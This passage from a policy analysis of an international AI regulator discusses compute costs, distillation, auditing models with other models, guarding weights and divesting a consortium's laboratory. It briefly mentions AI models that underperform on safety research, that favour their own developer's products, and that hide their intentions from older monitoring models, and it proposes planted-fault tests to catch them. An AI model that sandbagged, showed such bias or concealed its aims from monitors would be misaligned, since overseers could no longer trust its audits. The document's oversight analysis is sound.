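Developers somewhat behind the frontier spend far less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. Among Chinese developers, MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months and Z.ai spent $183 million in six. At those rates, Anthropic's annual spending is about 22 times MiniMax's and 11 times Z.ai's. Both Chinese companies have probably raised their spending since, but so have their American competitors.

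How far a developer with this budget trails the frontier depends on the test. Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from China. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot easily prepare for. A regulator aiming to stay a year behind could therefore probably do so on a tenth of a frontier developer's research budget or less.

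Trailing the frontier is cheap partly because methods improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expects the computing power needed to reach a given capability to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At constant prices, a model that cost $500 million to train could then cost between $2.5 million and $250 million a year later, with $25 million as the central guess. That range is too wide for a budget and leaves out the cost of experiments, so MiniMax's and Z.ai's actual spending is a better guide.

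These costs are separate from the price of using a model. A safety laboratory that trained no large models would still pay to run its licensees' models many thousands of times. The price per run could fall while the number of runs needed for a thorough test rose.

Followers also depend on leaders when they train on text produced by a frontier model, a shortcut that developers loosely call *distillation*. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation probably makes up for part, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of computing power, and notes that frontier developers could keep their best models for themselves or for chosen customers. A regulator could secure access by making it a condition of the licence. But a regulator that copied its licensees' models by distillation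 would learn little about how those models got their abilities, which is the main thing it would want to know.

### Using models to check models

An auditor of AI developers needs strong models as well as people. A single developer's agents can produce far more records than any team could read, and a capable model speeds up the search for weaknesses in another model's safeguards by suggesting attacks. If the regulator trains no frontier models, it has to get this help elsewhere, most likely from a company it licenses.

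The company could limit the service or infer what the regulator is investigating from its queries. The regulator could prevent both by running a copy of the model on its own machines. It would be harder to know whether the model was performing as well as it could, as OpenAI found with its own safety research, and a model might also rate its own developer's products too favorably. The regulator should use models from at least two competing developers and plant known faults in the records to test whether each model finds them.

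The auditor could also use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are public, but these would leave it some months behind. The average gap on Epoch AI's index is eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the gap in cyber skills has narrowed to four to seven months for recent models, from six to ten through most of 2025. An auditor can do plenty of useful work with a model that is half a year old, but not if it is looking for a skill that only the newest models have, such as hiding their intentions from older ones.

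A full laboratory would free the regulator from this dependence as long as its models kept up with the licensees' models. If they fell behind, the regulator would have to borrow the licensees' models anyway, and its officials might be slow to admit that a competitor's model was better at auditing.

### Guarding the weights

A regulator that stops training still has to protect the models it has already trained. Today a stolen model loses much of its value within a year, because models of similar strength become available for free. After a monopoly, a stolen model might keep its value much longer, because nobody outside the consortium would have been allowed to train anything comparable. The consortium's last models might be the most dangerous in the world until licensees caught up.

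A laboratory behind the frontier would also need to guard its weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A regulator that trained a model of that strength for research would have to protect it even if better models existed.

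Under Forethought's plan for split weights, two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model. This would suit models in storage, but running a model requires decrypting it, and a laboratory that uses models every day cannot get approval from six governments each time. The regulator could keep a few older models in use for comparison, encrypt and store those it might need for an investigation, and delete the rest.

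If the regulator kept copies of all its licensees' models in one building, a thief could steal them all in a single break-in. The regulator could reduce this risk by testing most models on the licensees' premises, with its own staff in control. It would then need its own secure site only for tests that licensees must not see.

### Who gets what in a divestment

"Closing the laboratory" involves separate decisions about weights, training methods, chips and people. Governments could give each of them to a different recipient.

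The chips may be the most valuable part. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, by Epoch AI's estimate, and takes about two years. A developer that bought the consortium's data centres would gain those two years on its competitors. Governments would also lose money by hesitating, because the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by about 49 per cent a year, so the same performance costs less than half as much after two years.

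Governments could also keep the chips and rent them out. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a "compute bank", which would let outsiders use MAGIC's computing power remotely while its operators monitored their use. After a monopoly, this could help smaller developers and university researchers. But if the regulator ran the compute bank, it would be renting chips to the companies it licenses and would earn more when it approved larger training runs, so a separate body should collect the rent.

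The consortium cannot sell its scientists, but where they go matters as much as who buys its assets. If it released them from their non-compete clauses only when they joined the buyer, the buyer would get nearly all of them. Releasing everyone on the same day would let competitors bid for them. The regulator would struggle to keep many, since even junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. It might do better to hire some for fixed terms before the laboratory closes, while they are still looking for work.

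Governments have to choose whether to sell the weights and methods to one buyer, license them to all developers on the same terms, publish them, or destroy them. Publishing the methods might help safety but could also spread dangerous techniques, and nobody can take back published weights. Forethought's design would make any transfer slow, because it would require a two-thirds majority of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Decrypting the weights would also require six founders' keys, so any four founders could block a handover by withholding theirs.

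### The buyer as a licensee

A single buyer would probably become a favoured licensee even if nobody intended it. Its engineers would be the auditors' former colleagues and would know which arguments persuaded them. A rejection would also embarrass the regulator by implying that the consortium had been running a dangerous laboratory.

The terms of sale could make this worse. If the regulator took shares in the buyer, or royalties on its future models, it would profit from every licence it granted the buyer. To avoid an overlap as long as the NASD's with Nasdaq, an AI treaty should require the buyer to make a single cash payment to the member states, and the sale to be complete before the regulator considers its first application. Another body could then decide the buyer's first few applications.

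Several buyers would be better than one. Hausenloy and colleagues consider replacing MAGIC's single site with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They see drawbacks for security and control. But a consortium organised this way could later become several independent companies, so no single company would inherit everything, and it would have explored more than one design in the meantime. Splitting a single integrated laboratory would mean breaking up working teams.

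### Rebuilding lost skill

Governments might hesitate to divest because they fear never regaining the skill. But good researchers can evidently catch up on a method once they know it works, and they have sometimes done so quickly. Epoch AI points out that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several developers also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

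They were active researchers, though, and a regulator that had lost its own would first have to hire some. It would also need machines. The computing power used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, so after three years away a laboratory would face training runs 125 times as large as its last one. If the cost of a run grew 3.5-fold a year, it would be about 43 times as high. Returning to the frontier would mean building a new organisation the size of a company, probably with a two-year wait for data centres.

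After divesting, a regulator would have little chance of returning to the frontier, but it could rebuild a laboratory that trails the frontier within a year or two if it had money and could hire. Giving up the full laboratory is therefore less risky than giving up the safety laboratory, whose staff would be the ones who could tell the government that it needed to start building again.

### A laboratory a year behind

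As a compromise, the regulator could keep training models, but only ones less advanced than its licensees' models. Its staff would practise the whole process, see where training goes wrong, and be able to test a developer's claim that a safer method is impractical. This would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than tens of billions. Since few customers pay much for last year's model, the regulator would be less tempted to compete, and a ban on sales would be easier to keep.

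The treaty would have to define "behind" by capability, because the same amount of computing power produces a much better model each year. It could, for example, forbid the laboratory to train any model stronger than the best one that licensees had released twelve months earlier. The treaty should require private benchmarks for this comparison, since public ones seem to make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

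A trailing laboratory would miss whatever appears only in the newest models, which are the ones the regulator has to license. Its staff could also still become loyal to their own methods. It makes most sense as an addition to a safety laboratory with full access to licensees' models, and only if experiments on smaller models leave real gaps in the staff's knowledge.

### A public developer under another roof

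A government that wants to own a frontier laboratory could put it under an organisation separate from the regulator, with its own board and budget, and make it apply for licences like any other developer. The government would keep a source of expertise that no company owns, and the regulator could borrow the laboratory's engineers to examine other developers' models, provided those developers agreed or the law protected their secrets.

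The main weakness of this design is that it removes the regulator's conflict of interest but leaves one for the governments, which would pay for both bodies. A minister who had just approved $10 billion for the public developer would not welcome a refusal from the regulator. Separate leadership helps only if the regulator's head has a fixed term and the treaty leaves no exemption for "research" models. The public developer would also bear the full cost of building frontier models, so it would have to sell them or persuade governments to increase its budget several-fold each year.

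### Outside judges

If the regulator insists on keeping a full laboratory, another body should at least license its models. This could be a panel of national testing institutes with the power to refuse a licence. The American nuclear regulator reviews naval reactors but can only advise. That is enough for a cautious organisation with one customer, but probably not for one that competes with others to sell models.

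Such a panel would address leniency towards the regulator's own models. It would not stop the regulator from being too strict with its competitors, so rejected applicants would need a right to appeal to the panel. It also could not stop the regulator's auditors from learning trade secrets useful to its laboratory.

The panel could measure the regulator's bias by testing some of the same models. In the invented example, suppose the panel has no bias and a standard error of 4, while the regulator has a standard error of 2. The difference between their scores on one test then has a standard error of about 4.5. Detecting a bias of 3.5 points at two standard errors would take about seven paired tests, and detecting a bias of 1.1 points would take about 66. If the bias were the same for all models, the panel could test seven models ten times each. But if the regulator were unfair only to one unusual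 design, all 66 tests would have to be on models of that design, and there might be only one such model.
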